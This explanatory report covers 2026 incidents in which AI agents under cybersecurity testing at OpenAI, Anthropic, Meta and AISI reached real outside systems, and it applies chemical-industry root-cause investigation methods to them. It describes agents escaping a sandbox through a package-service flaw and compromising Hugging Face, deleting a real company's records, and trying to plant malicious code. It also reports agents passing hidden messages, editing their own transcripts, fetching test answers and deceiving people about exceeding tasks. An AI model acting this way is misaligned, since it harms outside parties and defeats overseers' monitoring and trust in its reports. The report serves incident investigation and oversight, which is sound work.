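# Root-cause investigation of incidents in AI agent testing

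## What is an incident in AI agent testing, and what happened in 2026?

A root-cause investigation works back from an accident to the failures in how an organisation manages its work, so that the organisation can correct them. The chemical industry has long investigated explosions and leaks in this way. In less than three weeks in the summer of 2026, three American AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed accidents in which AI systems under test had acted against real companies or people who had no part in the test. An outside firm reported a milder case involving a model from Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing.

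### Agents and how developers test them

An AI model by itself only turns text into text. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It issues a command, receives the result and issues another, so it can act as well as answer. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and an environment to work in. Changing the harness can greatly change the agent's behaviour. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as finding that the propensity to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions.

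An evaluation run is one attempt by an agent at one test task. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise with 122 runs across seven models, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. Each run leaves a transcript, which records what the agent did and what came back. The transcript often includes the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before and between its actions. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic (2026) estimated that the runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, in which the model alternated between reasoning and acting with no human turn in between. Such a transcript is a more detailed record than investigators of chemical accidents usually have, but a model does not always write down everything that influences its actions, and Anthropic calls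 the chain of thought a useful but imperfect tool.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions away from real systems. The isolation is often incomplete because agents need things from outside. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions. OpenAI also gave agents access to an internal package manager, a service that supplies ready-made software, so they could install what they needed for their tasks. The test gave agents no internet access, but it depended on this service, which could reach the internet for the limited purpose of downloading packages.

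Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises. The tester hides secret information, called the flag, on a machine in a fictional network, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. The task usually doesn't specify a method, so finding an unexpected way in counts as skill.

Developers run such tests with some production safeguards switched off. Their public models come with classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block dangerous activity. If a filter stopped the agent halfway through a break-in, the test would measure the filter rather than the agent's ability. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that it wants to know the model's maximal ability so that it can design the safeguards a released version will need. AISI disables the filters for much the same reason. In the tests that went wrong, Anthropic's models kept their safety training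 but lacked the classifiers and the usual monitoring for misuse. Anthropic says this practice is safe only if the test is properly contained. Without the filters, a gap in the sandbox matters far more than it would for the public product.

### Incidents and near misses

An agent-testing incident is an event in which an agent under test affects, or tries to affect, systems or people outside the test without authorisation. The event does not have to cause harm. In the most serious sequence of events at AISI, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm but still treats the event as a serious incident.

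Authorisation is the harder half of the definition. AISI meant its agents to attack only a simulated network, but it had also given them internet access to download tools. OpenAI (2026) noted that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could and could not use that access. Their actions were unauthorised in the sense that the testers never intended them. An investigator should record both what the testers intended and whether a written rule forbade each action.

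A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The malicious code at AISI was both an incident, because the agent acted on outsiders, and a near miss, because the maintainer caught it. Other bodies classify events by harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that sorts AI events into incidents and hazards, with AI-generated explanations. Its *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) finds harm to property and disruption of operations, while its *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) notes that no direct harm occurred. Sorting by harm is a reasonable way to count damage, but it is less useful for learning because the same open connection can lead to harm or no harm.

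### How a test reaches the outside world

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people had lumped together incidents caused by different failures. He separated them by how the agents got onto the internet.

Sometimes an agent escapes isolation. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, so they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in the package service to get it. They then compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported an intrusion.

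Sometimes testers connect a test to the internet by mistake. This happened to Anthropic, Meta and, in a case separate from the Hugging Face one, OpenAI. All three were working with Irregular, a testing company in Tel Aviv. In the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, the agents were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, so they could mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise.

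Sometimes testers connect the sandbox to the internet on purpose, as AISI did. No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox. The institute had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and says it did not reassess that risk quickly enough as the models improved.

| Disclosed by | Date in 2026 | Situation | Most serious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Agents found a way out of isolation | Agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
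| Anthropic | 30 July | Connected by mistake | An agent copied user data from a real company and deleted records |
| AISI | 4 August | Connected on purpose | An agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and failed |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Connected by mistake | An agent exploited a real website and used credentials it found to operate it |
| Meta | 5 August | Connected by mistake | A model exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems |
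| Frontier Security, on Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 6 August | One outside site left reachable by mistake | The model fetched the test's answers; it attacked nobody |

The dates are when the incidents were disclosed, and some of them happened much earlier. Anthropic first reported three incidents, the earliest from April. In August it found transcripts that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

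### Was it all misconfiguration?

Misconfiguration explains only some of that summer's incidents, although it is commonly given as the cause of all of them. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a CNN report in which Meta attributes its breach to an inadvertent testing error, similar to the earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Misconfiguration does account for the website that an OpenAI model exploited in Irregular's test. At Hugging Face, however, the agents defeated a control that was in place, and AISI had left the connection open on purpose. AISI did find errors in some of its task prompts that made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

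Some coverage makes the opposite mistake. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) describes models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as all escaping their test environments, but Anthropic's and Meta's had an open connection from the start. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* cites a law firm's warning that treating the failures as the same could lead organisations to the wrong corrective measures. For example, a lab that blames a configuration fault will check its configuration, but at AISI that check would have found nothing wrong.

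A misconfiguration, where there was one, explains how an agent could reach a stranger's server but not why the agent attacked that server. Anthropic at first judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the model's disposition to act as its developers intend. Anthropic later withdrew much of that judgment after finding that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that the model was willing to take harmful actions to finish it.

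Outside experts emphasise different causes. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and that talk of AI going rogue hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo Research, finds it striking that agents from several developers repeatedly chose routes nobody had authorised, which suggests to him a persistent problem that isn't limited to one company. Both views can be right, so an investigation that examined only the network settings or only the model would miss part of the cause.

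Martin did see one common failure, which was that nobody was monitoring the tests. This slightly overstates the failure at OpenAI, where a monitoring tool had raised an alert about the agents' activity two weeks before they got into Hugging Face.

### Meta

A Meta spokesperson said on 5 August that a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation", and that the model had exploited a security vulnerability at another company, much as in the earlier cases at other developers. Meta did not name the company and had not released a full incident report when ComplexDiscovery compared the cases that August.

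The remaining details come from the press. Mann's report for The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited one unnamed person for the claim that the model had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta has not confirmed the changes. It is unclear whether Meta has confirmed which model was involved. ComplexDiscovery writes as though it had, but AI Incident Database's *Meta AI Model Reportedly Exploited Security Vulnerability in Real Third-Party Service* (2026) states that it had not. The press accounts are also a poor basis for a timeline, because CNN reports that the spokesperson confirmed the breach on the Wednesday, while Fortune (2026) dates the first press report to the Thursday.

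Irregular's spokesperson said the Meta incident came from the same fault in the evaluation environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. OpenAI also traced its website case to an environment that had produced related incidents at other labs. If both accounts are right, a problem at one contractor affected three developers' tests, and none of them could fully investigate it alone.

It also leaves Meta's own part unexplained. Anthropic conceded that both it and Irregular could have checked the connections beforehand and read the logs more closely, whereas Meta's statement covers only Irregular's error. In a letter of 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked questions much closer to those an investigator would ask, challenging Meta's containment, its real-time detection of anomalies and how it authorises tests with reduced guardrails.

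### Moonshot

In the Moonshot case, the developer disclosed nothing. Frontier Security, an American startup that sells model evaluations, was testing Kimi K3 on defensive security tasks in an environment built with Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the model probed its environment, found that it could reach the code-sharing site GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's official files, and searched them for the solutions.

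This is reward hacking, which means earning a good score by a route the task's designers did not intend. The first headlines described something more serious. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026) reported Frontier's claim that the model had escaped. On 8 August Frontier clarified that the sandbox had blocked most of the web but allowed access to GitHub, which was on a list of sites permitted for package maintenance. The case is a near miss at most, because the model took public files from a public site.

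AISI and Frontier disagreed publicly about who was at fault. AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users of Inspect are responsible for configuring it. Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, granted that the sandbox leaked but argued that Kimi K3 had taken advantage, which he took as a sign that it lacked the internal guardrails of other models. That inference is weak. Frontier also warned that any capable model with similar tools would probe for the same leaks, and if so, the behaviour is weak evidence about Kimi K3 in particular. Singer also called it "a very good hacking model", but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models in cyber ability.

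Moonshot declined to comment on the test when a Chinese newspaper asked about it (每日经济新闻, *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！*, 2026). The closest it came to a statement was on 24 October, when it said it had reduced the cyber-offensive capabilities of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

### What an investigation is for

The purpose of investigating such an incident is to stop it from happening again. OpenAI's own inquiry aimed to reconstruct what the agents did, understand why the safeguards failed and prevent a recurrence. Other work starts at the same time, often with the same people and records, and people can easily confuse it with the investigation.

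Officials and lawyers want to know who is responsible for the damage. In August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI calling for more details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported. The labs' contracts with their evaluators are not public, so it is unknown how they divided liability. These questions are legitimate, and Martin wants a system of accountability for what agents do, but identifying the responsible party is enough to answer them. A finding that Irregular misconfigured the environment might settle a claim, but it would not explain why a lab's own checks had missed an open connection for months.

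People who expect punishment tend to say less, so blame gets in the way of an investigation. Anthropic cites the software industry's custom of the blameless postmortem, a written review that looks for the causes of a failure without assigning blame. It says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

Restoring service is perhaps the easiest to mistake for an investigation, because both end with a repair. In early July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had compromised the package service. The staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the vulnerable routes they knew of and resumed cybersecurity testing on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not yet know that agents had been using the service to pass messages to one another, and on 8 July agents found another way to do so.

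## How does the chemical industry investigate an accident?

After an accident at an American chemical plant, federal law requires the company to investigate. The main rule is 29 CFR 1910.119, issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Paragraph (m) of the rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) covers investigations in about 200 words and leaves nearly all of the method to the company.

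Companies can take the method from published guidance. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) summarises guidance from its Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) on how to run an investigation programme. *Handbook for Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (Wood and Allford, 2025), written for the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, explains how to draw lessons from an accident, including lessons for people who were not involved.

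Contra Costa Health's *Incident Investigation* (2024) is guidance for hazardous plants in a Californian county with several oil refineries. In an example from the guidance, an operator adds the wrong amount of an ingredient to a batch reactor, a vessel that makes a product one load at a time. The reaction runs away, producing heat faster than the cooling can remove it, and the vessel explodes.

### Which events trigger an investigation

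Under the OSHA rule, an employer must investigate every incident that resulted in, or could reasonably have resulted in, a catastrophic release of a highly hazardous chemical. A catastrophic release is a major uncontrolled emission, fire or explosion that puts employees in serious danger. The rule also covers near misses, so the company would have had to investigate even if the operator had brought the runaway reaction under control in time.

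Wood and Allford distinguish near misses, in which a substance escapes without serious consequences, from potential accidents, in which something stops an unsafe act or condition before anything escapes. As an example of an ignored warning, they cite the 2015 warehouse fire and explosion at the port of Tianjin, China, which killed 165 people. The event that set off the disaster had also happened there months earlier with little effect, but the operator had made no effort to learn from it.

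Not every small event needs a full inquiry. AIChE describes three levels: a root-cause analysis, a lighter "apparent cause" analysis, and recording the event so that analysts can look for trends. Trends can reveal problems that look like bad luck in a single case. Wood and Allford cite a study of 85 incidents at hazardous-waste sites, 27 of which began with a reaction caused by contaminants in the incoming waste. That pattern suggests that the industry needs to identify waste better before processing it.

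In agent testing, the equivalent trigger would be any run in which an agent reached an outsider's system without authorisation, or could reasonably have done so. What could reasonably have happened is harder to judge than in a chemical plant, where engineers know how much of a chemical a tank holds and what happens if it escapes. Almost any run with an open connection to outside systems might have gone wrong, and a large lab has far too many runs to investigate each one. Labs would probably need the lighter levels of analysis even more than plants do.

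### Securing the site and appointing a team

Emergency crews first make the plant safe. Investigators then close off the area so that nobody moves or cleans anything before they photograph it. The employer must begin the investigation within 48 hours of the incident.

A lab secures its site by stopping the runs, revoking the agents' credentials and saving copies of the machines, the logs and the exact version of the model. The lab can copy digital evidence perfectly, whereas a chemical plant can't copy wreckage. But digital evidence is also easier to lose, because engineers often set cloud machines to be deleted automatically after use, and some of the evidence is on the victim's servers.

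The 48-hour limit would work badly for AI labs. Everyone at a plant notices an explosion, but one of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months. The 48 hours would have to start when the lab discovers the incident, so the limit would never take effect at a lab that didn't look for incidents.

The OSHA rule also requires an investigation team. At least one member must know the process involved, and the team must include a contractor's employee if the incident involved the contractor's work. The other members need enough knowledge and experience to investigate thoroughly. Apart from any contractor's employee, the whole team may work for the company, because paragraph (m) does not require investigators to be independent. The employer must give the team whatever information it needs, including trade secrets, but may ask members to sign confidentiality agreements.

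AIChE adds that people with formal training usually lead investigations. A serious incident needs a team from several disciplines, while one or two people can handle a minor one. The team should work near the scene, because remote investigations are rarely effective. When people are seriously injured or a regulator may act, the legal department often takes over managing the investigation. This is understandable but has a drawback, because lawyers want to limit what the company admits.

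A lab's investigation team would need someone who built the harness, someone who knows the model and, for the tests run with Irregular, an Irregular employee. The comparison is weakest for the contractor. The OSHA rule is written for contractors who come to the owner's plant to repair or renovate it. Irregular worked for competing developers, and nothing in the rule would let one company's investigators see another's records.

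### Collecting evidence and building a timeline

Investigators collect interviews, paper and electronic records, photographs and video. They also note where things were and have physical remains analysed. After the reactor explosion, they would want the temperature record, the record of what the operator weighed out, and the copy of the procedure the operator was using.

The equivalents in agent testing are the transcripts, the network logs, the task instructions, the harness's settings and interviews with the people who set up the test. Investigators can also repeat a run, which they cannot do with a chemical accident. But a repeat is a new experiment, because a model can act differently on the same instructions and the outside server will have changed. It also has to use a replica of that server, or it risks a second incident. Twenty repeats might show how often an agent attacks, but investigators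 need the original records to establish what it did the first time.

The team then puts the events in order. Wood and Allford describe a Joint Research Centre project in which experts analysed first the chronology of each accident, then its direct causes and then its underlying causes. The chronology comes first because investigators need to know the sequence of events before they can assign a cause to each one. A useful timeline of the reactor accident would start long before the explosion, when the company revised its procedure and an old copy stayed in use.

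A transcript provides a timeline of the run but omits the earlier decisions that made the run possible. Someone may have approved internet access in an email months before, and the investigation's timeline has to include that too. When many agents work at once, investigators must also merge the agents' transcripts with logs from other companies, whose clocks may not be synchronized.

### Immediate causes, causal factors and root causes

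The immediate cause is the event that directly set off the accident. In the reactor example, the operator added the wrong amount of an ingredient.

A causal factor is an event or condition without which the accident would not have happened or would have been less severe. The wrong amount is one. Another is that the operator did not take the steps the current procedure prescribes when the temperature rises. A third is that the operator was working from an outdated copy, which did not cover this situation.

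A root cause is a correctable failure in how the organisation manages its work, and it explains one or more causal factors. Here the root cause is a failure in the company's document control, which allowed an old procedure to stay in use. Each kind of cause suggests a different repair. A company that stops at the immediate cause will retrain or punish the operator, and one that stops at the outdated copy will replace that copy. Only a company that repairs its document control also protects its other units, which may have old copies too. AIChE says more generally that removing root causes can reduce whole categories of incidents.

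Poor document control explains why the operator in this example did not stop the runaway reaction, but not why the wrong amount went into the reactor. That error needs its own root cause, perhaps in the training or in how the plant measures ingredients. Investigators should expect to find several root causes. The chapter of *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* previewed on GlobalSpec attributes many major accidents to several safeguards failing at the same time.

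The terms for causes vary between guides, which can confuse anyone who compares reports. Contra Costa Health counts immediate and root causes among the causal factors, while AIChE notes that some people use "direct causes" to mean causal factors. Wood and Allford prefer three layers: the immediate cause (a pipe broke), the underlying cause (the maintenance programme had a defect), and the root cause (the programme was out of date). Investigators usually draw the links between causes as a diagram.

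In Anthropic's incidents, the immediate cause was an agent's attack on a real company's system. The open internet connection and the statement in the agent's instructions that it had no internet access were both causal factors. A root cause might be that nobody was responsible for checking the connection before a test began.

AISI's delay in reassessing open internet access resembles a failure of what chemical engineers call "management of change". The Code of Federal Regulations requires a company to consider the effect on safety before it changes its chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, unless the change is a replacement that meets the original design specification. A new model fits into the same harness as the old one, so testers can easily treat it as a like-for-like replacement when the change is more like switching to a more hazardous chemical.

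The analogy has a more serious weakness at this step. The same ingredients react the same way under the same conditions, but an agent may attack in one run and not in the next. Its tendency to attack is a causal factor that comes from its training, and investigators may be unable to trace it to a management failure that anyone knows how to correct.

### Writing recommendations and following them up

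Under the OSHA rule the report must contain at least:

- the date of the incident
- the date the investigation began
- a description of the incident
- the factors that contributed to it
- any recommendations

The University of Washington's *Four Step Incident Investigation Process*, a training module on OSHA's method, advises report writers to consider who will read the report, including their successors in future years. This is good advice for AI labs, where someone reading a report two years later may not know how an old harness worked.

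Wood and Allford point out that several causes can lead to one lesson and one cause to several, so a team cannot derive recommendations mechanically from causes. For the reactor, the team might recommend replacing the outdated copy, searching the rest of the plant for others and changing how the company withdraws old documents. Contra Costa Health routinely expects such a search, since it tells companies to find out how far a problem extends across the whole site.

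A lab might recommend closing a connection, assigning someone to check it, or reviewing the risk before each new model. These recommendations will probably become outdated sooner than a chemical plant's, because a sandbox that contained one model may not contain the next, while a reactor may run the same chemistry for decades.

The employer must then have a system for promptly resolving the findings and recommendations, and must document what it did. It must review the report with everyone whose work the findings affect, including any contractors' employees, and keep the report for five years. Paragraph (m) does not require the employer to publish it.

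The five years match another part of the rule, which requires a company to update its analysis of a process's hazards at least every five years. The analysis must take account of earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, so old reports are useful when it is updated. Labs could also use old reports in their risk assessments for new tests, but it would be better to update those assessments when a new model arrives than on a fixed schedule.

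Checking a repair is easier in an AI lab than in a chemical plant, because testers can rerun the same task and see whether the agent still gets out. But a pass doesn't prove that the agent is contained, because it may find another way out, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

### Does the law require root causes?

The OSHA rule requires only contributing factors and does not mention root causes, so a company could probably blame the reactor accident on the operator's mistake and still comply.

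The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has gone further, at least in its written rules. Its risk management rule covers sites that hold more than a set quantity of listed toxic or flammable substances. EPA added a requirement to analyze root causes in 2017, but its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* notes that most of the key provisions from that year never took effect. The agency withdrew or changed many of them in 2019 and restored the root-cause requirement in 2024. The 2024 version applies to facilities that have reported an accident, according to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists. Companies must comply by 10 May 2027, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a page by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

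In February 2026 EPA proposed to cut back the 2024 rule. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) lists 14 subjects for change. Root-cause analysis is not one of them, and the table of expected savings has no entry for dropping it. But EPA also says in one sentence that it is moving away from the 2024 rule's "new auditing and investigation requirements" for facilities with a single accident, which raises some doubt. The consultancies ALL4 and Kenexis both conclude that the root-cause analysis requirement and its date would survive, and the rest of the proposal supports that conclusion.

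The proposal had drawn about 31,000 comments when the comment period closed in May, and Spencer Fane expected a final rule late in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The federal regulatory agenda lists the rule as proposed (*View Rule*), and EPA does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. The root-cause duty is therefore law, but companies do not yet have to comply with it. The duty would also produce few investigations, because EPA counted 81 accidents in 2023 among 11,510 registered facilities.

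Contra Costa County already requires what EPA has postponed. Its ordinance, and a matching one in the city of Richmond, require a root-cause analysis after every major chemical accident or release. A release of a regulated substance counts as major if it meets any one of several tests:

- it kills someone
- it puts at least three people in hospital for 24 hours or more
- it causes damage initially estimated at $500,000 or more
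- it forms a flammable vapour cloud of more than 5,000 pounds

Contra Costa Health requires companies to have a process for identifying near misses. Companies may choose a simpler method to investigate them, but must still consider "human systems" as causes. The term covers written and unwritten policies, procedures and practices, as well as safety culture where it influences what people do. A near-miss investigation that stopped at the operator's mistake would therefore not satisfy these rules.

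Fixed thresholds like these would be useful for agent testing because they stop a company from deciding after an accident that its own case was too small to analyse. They are harder to write for agents because an intrusion can't be measured in pounds. A lab might have to measure the number of outside systems an agent entered, the level of access it gained or the number of records it copied.

### Single-, double- and triple-loop learning

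A company can find a root cause and still learn little from it. Wood and Allford distinguish three levels of learning, using a theory that began with Chris Argyris, an American scholar of organisations, in 1977. Their example is a fire that starts when someone welds a tank that still contains residue. Single-loop learning corrects the specific situation, double-loop learning changes the policies and assumptions that allowed it, and triple-loop learning changes the organisation's culture or structure.

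| Loop | The welding fire | A possible counterpart in agent testing |
|---|---|---|
| Single | Purge any residue before welding starts | Close the connection the agent used |
| Double | Train staff to purge tanks properly | Require a check of the sandbox before every series of tests |
| Triple | Managers assume that purging is simple and needs little training | Managers assume that a test is harmless because its targets are fictional |

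In a 2013 survey, inspectors of hazardous sites in the EU reported common faults in operators' investigations of their own accidents. Investigators often searched for root causes too shallowly or too narrowly, and focused on engineering faults at the expense of management and human factors. Companies often repaired the equipment that had failed but not similar equipment elsewhere. Some investigated mainly to meet a formal requirement or to fend off legal claims. The survey collected inspectors' impressions and did not count reports, but inspectors read a great many of them.

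The third loop is the rarest. Wood and Allford say this is because an organisation has little motive to criticise itself, and because reorganisations and changes of leadership erase what it has learned. They point to BP, where an explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005 and the blowout of the Macondo well killed 11 in 2010. The two accidents had very similar causes, including neglected maintenance and inappropriate cost-cutting.

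Independent investigators and safety boards sometimes look for organisational causes of this kind, but they also struggle to find them, partly because the people involved remember the critical decisions differently. AI labs have little advantage, since a transcript doesn't show why a manager approved the test.

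## How does a lab learn that an incident has happened, and what evidence must it keep?

A lab can run a test, record the score and never learn that the agent attacked an outside party in the process. The incidents of 2026 went undetected for between a few days and seven months, depending on who was monitoring and what they were looking for.

### Who noticed first

Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

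An alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, but it concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and nothing yet linked it to Hugging Face. Earlier alerts had not stopped the tests for long. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. In its first public statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and it credited Hugging Face with having already stopped the attack. Both statements are accurate, but identifying the attacker took evidence from both companies. If the victim had been a small firm with no security team, OpenAI might have repaired its own systems and never learned about the attack on that firm.

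On the morning of 28 July, AISI's own security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. AISI was lucky to catch them when it did, because the monitoring was designed for general security rather than for evaluations, and an agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have carried on for longer. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code had also noticed something wrong, but a maintainer has no obvious way to trace suspicious code to a government laboratory.

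Anthropic reports that it found its incidents by searching old transcripts, not through an alarm or a complaint from a victim. It says the two affected organisations it could reach at first had not detected anything. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry for Python software, automatically removed a malicious package that a model had uploaded, but Anthropic learned of the upload only from its own search.

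The press can also be first to make an incident public. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed an attack by its agents on a German wiki only after Reuters had written about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that does not fully address the claim about executives. If the employees are right, OpenAI detected the incident but mishandled the information afterwards.

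| Incident | What revealed it to the tester | Time from event to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | An internal alarm, combined with the victim's findings | About nine days |
| AISI | An alarm on outgoing traffic | Up to three days |
| Anthropic, first three | A search of old transcripts | About three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth | Collecting transcripts for outside investigators | About seven months |

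Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic's first search found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs. A random check of one run in a hundred would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a check of one in ten would have had about a 47% chance. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that he didn't understand why frontier labs failed to analyse their agents' logs, which he considered a basic part of monitoring. He is right in principle, although a lab that reviews every run must get through a very large volume of transcripts.

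### Counting small events

Chemical companies try to notice that a plant is becoming dangerous before it explodes. Injury counts are a poor guide to this, because falls and cuts have little to do with whether the pipes will hold. BP's injury rates had been improving before the Texas City explosion. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) recommended that the industry develop better indicators. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil and gas trade association, published Recommended Practice 754 (API RP 754), a standard that sorts events into four tiers. The right-hand column below gives a possible equivalent for each tier in agent testing.

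| Tier | In a plant | In agent testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release with serious consequences, such as a death, an evacuation or the escape of a large quantity | An agent enters an outsider's system and copies, changes or deletes data |
| 2 | A release with lesser consequences | An agent gets into an outsider's system but does little there |
| 3 | A challenge to a safeguard, such as a pressure beyond the safe operating limit | An agent probes the edge of its sandbox, or a filter blocks an attempt to get out |
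| 4 | A lapse in routine safety work, such as an overdue inspection | A test starts without a check of its network connections, or nobody reviews an alert |

Companies use common definitions for tiers 1 and 2 so that outsiders can compare one company with another. Tiers 3 and 4 are mainly for a plant's own managers. Events in the lower tiers should be much more frequent, so a worsening trend shows up there long before there are enough explosions to reveal it.

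Some of the 2026 incidents produced weak signals that a lab could have recorded automatically. In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, accidentally made its target unreachable. It realised it could no longer complete the task and tried to abort, but a fault in the harness prevented this. It started exploring other systems only after that, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run, Anthropic found. An alarm for failed attempts to abort would have drawn attention to the run before the model entered anyone's machine. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions without finding the flag in its test before it turned to a real company. Many of these tests are meant to be hard, so a long failure doesn't prove that something has gone wrong, but it is a reason for someone to check the run.

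Sandbox faults that do no harm, which a chemical plant would call near misses, belong in the same register. When Anthropic ran automated monitors over its recent internal evaluations in August, it found that models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these cases compromised systems outside the sandbox.

There is good evidence that small events are common. When it was published, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, where it picked the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared the remaining two anonymously.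 In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it.

METR's count covers more than agent-testing incidents, because it includes cases where an agent cheated on a task but affected no outsider. Most of the 44 cases would probably fall into tier 3 at most. The count can't be converted to a rate, since nobody knows how many runs the cases came from, and it depends heavily on who publishes. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it issues with each new model, supplied 21 of the cases, which may only mean that Anthropic writes more down. METR warns that much worse incidents may be missing because companies did not catch or report them. Still, the count is evidence that a lab with no small events in its register probably isn't looking for them.

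METR also found that no agent in the collection had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. This finding was reassuring in the spring but became less so in July, when some of OpenAI's agents altered parts of their own transcripts.

### Anthropic's search of its records

On 23 July, prompted by an accident OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier, Anthropic began looking for evidence that its own models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day after finding transcripts suggesting that the models had done so. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July, by which time it had reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have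 obtained internet access.

The weakness seems to have been in how Anthropic chose those runs. It had too many transcripts for people to sort and wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on AI agents to search them. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for a planned independent investigation by METR, and when it scanned them it found the January incident. The scan itself seems to have worked once it had the right transcripts.

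Anthropic then searched far more widely, covering roughly 481 million transcripts. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous abilities, many evaluations that had nothing to do with cybersecurity, records of training, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. The search had two stages:

1. A scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.
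2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, gets the sequence wrong, because Anthropic had already found all four before the search. But the article points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it, and that almost no other developer could afford to search on this scale.

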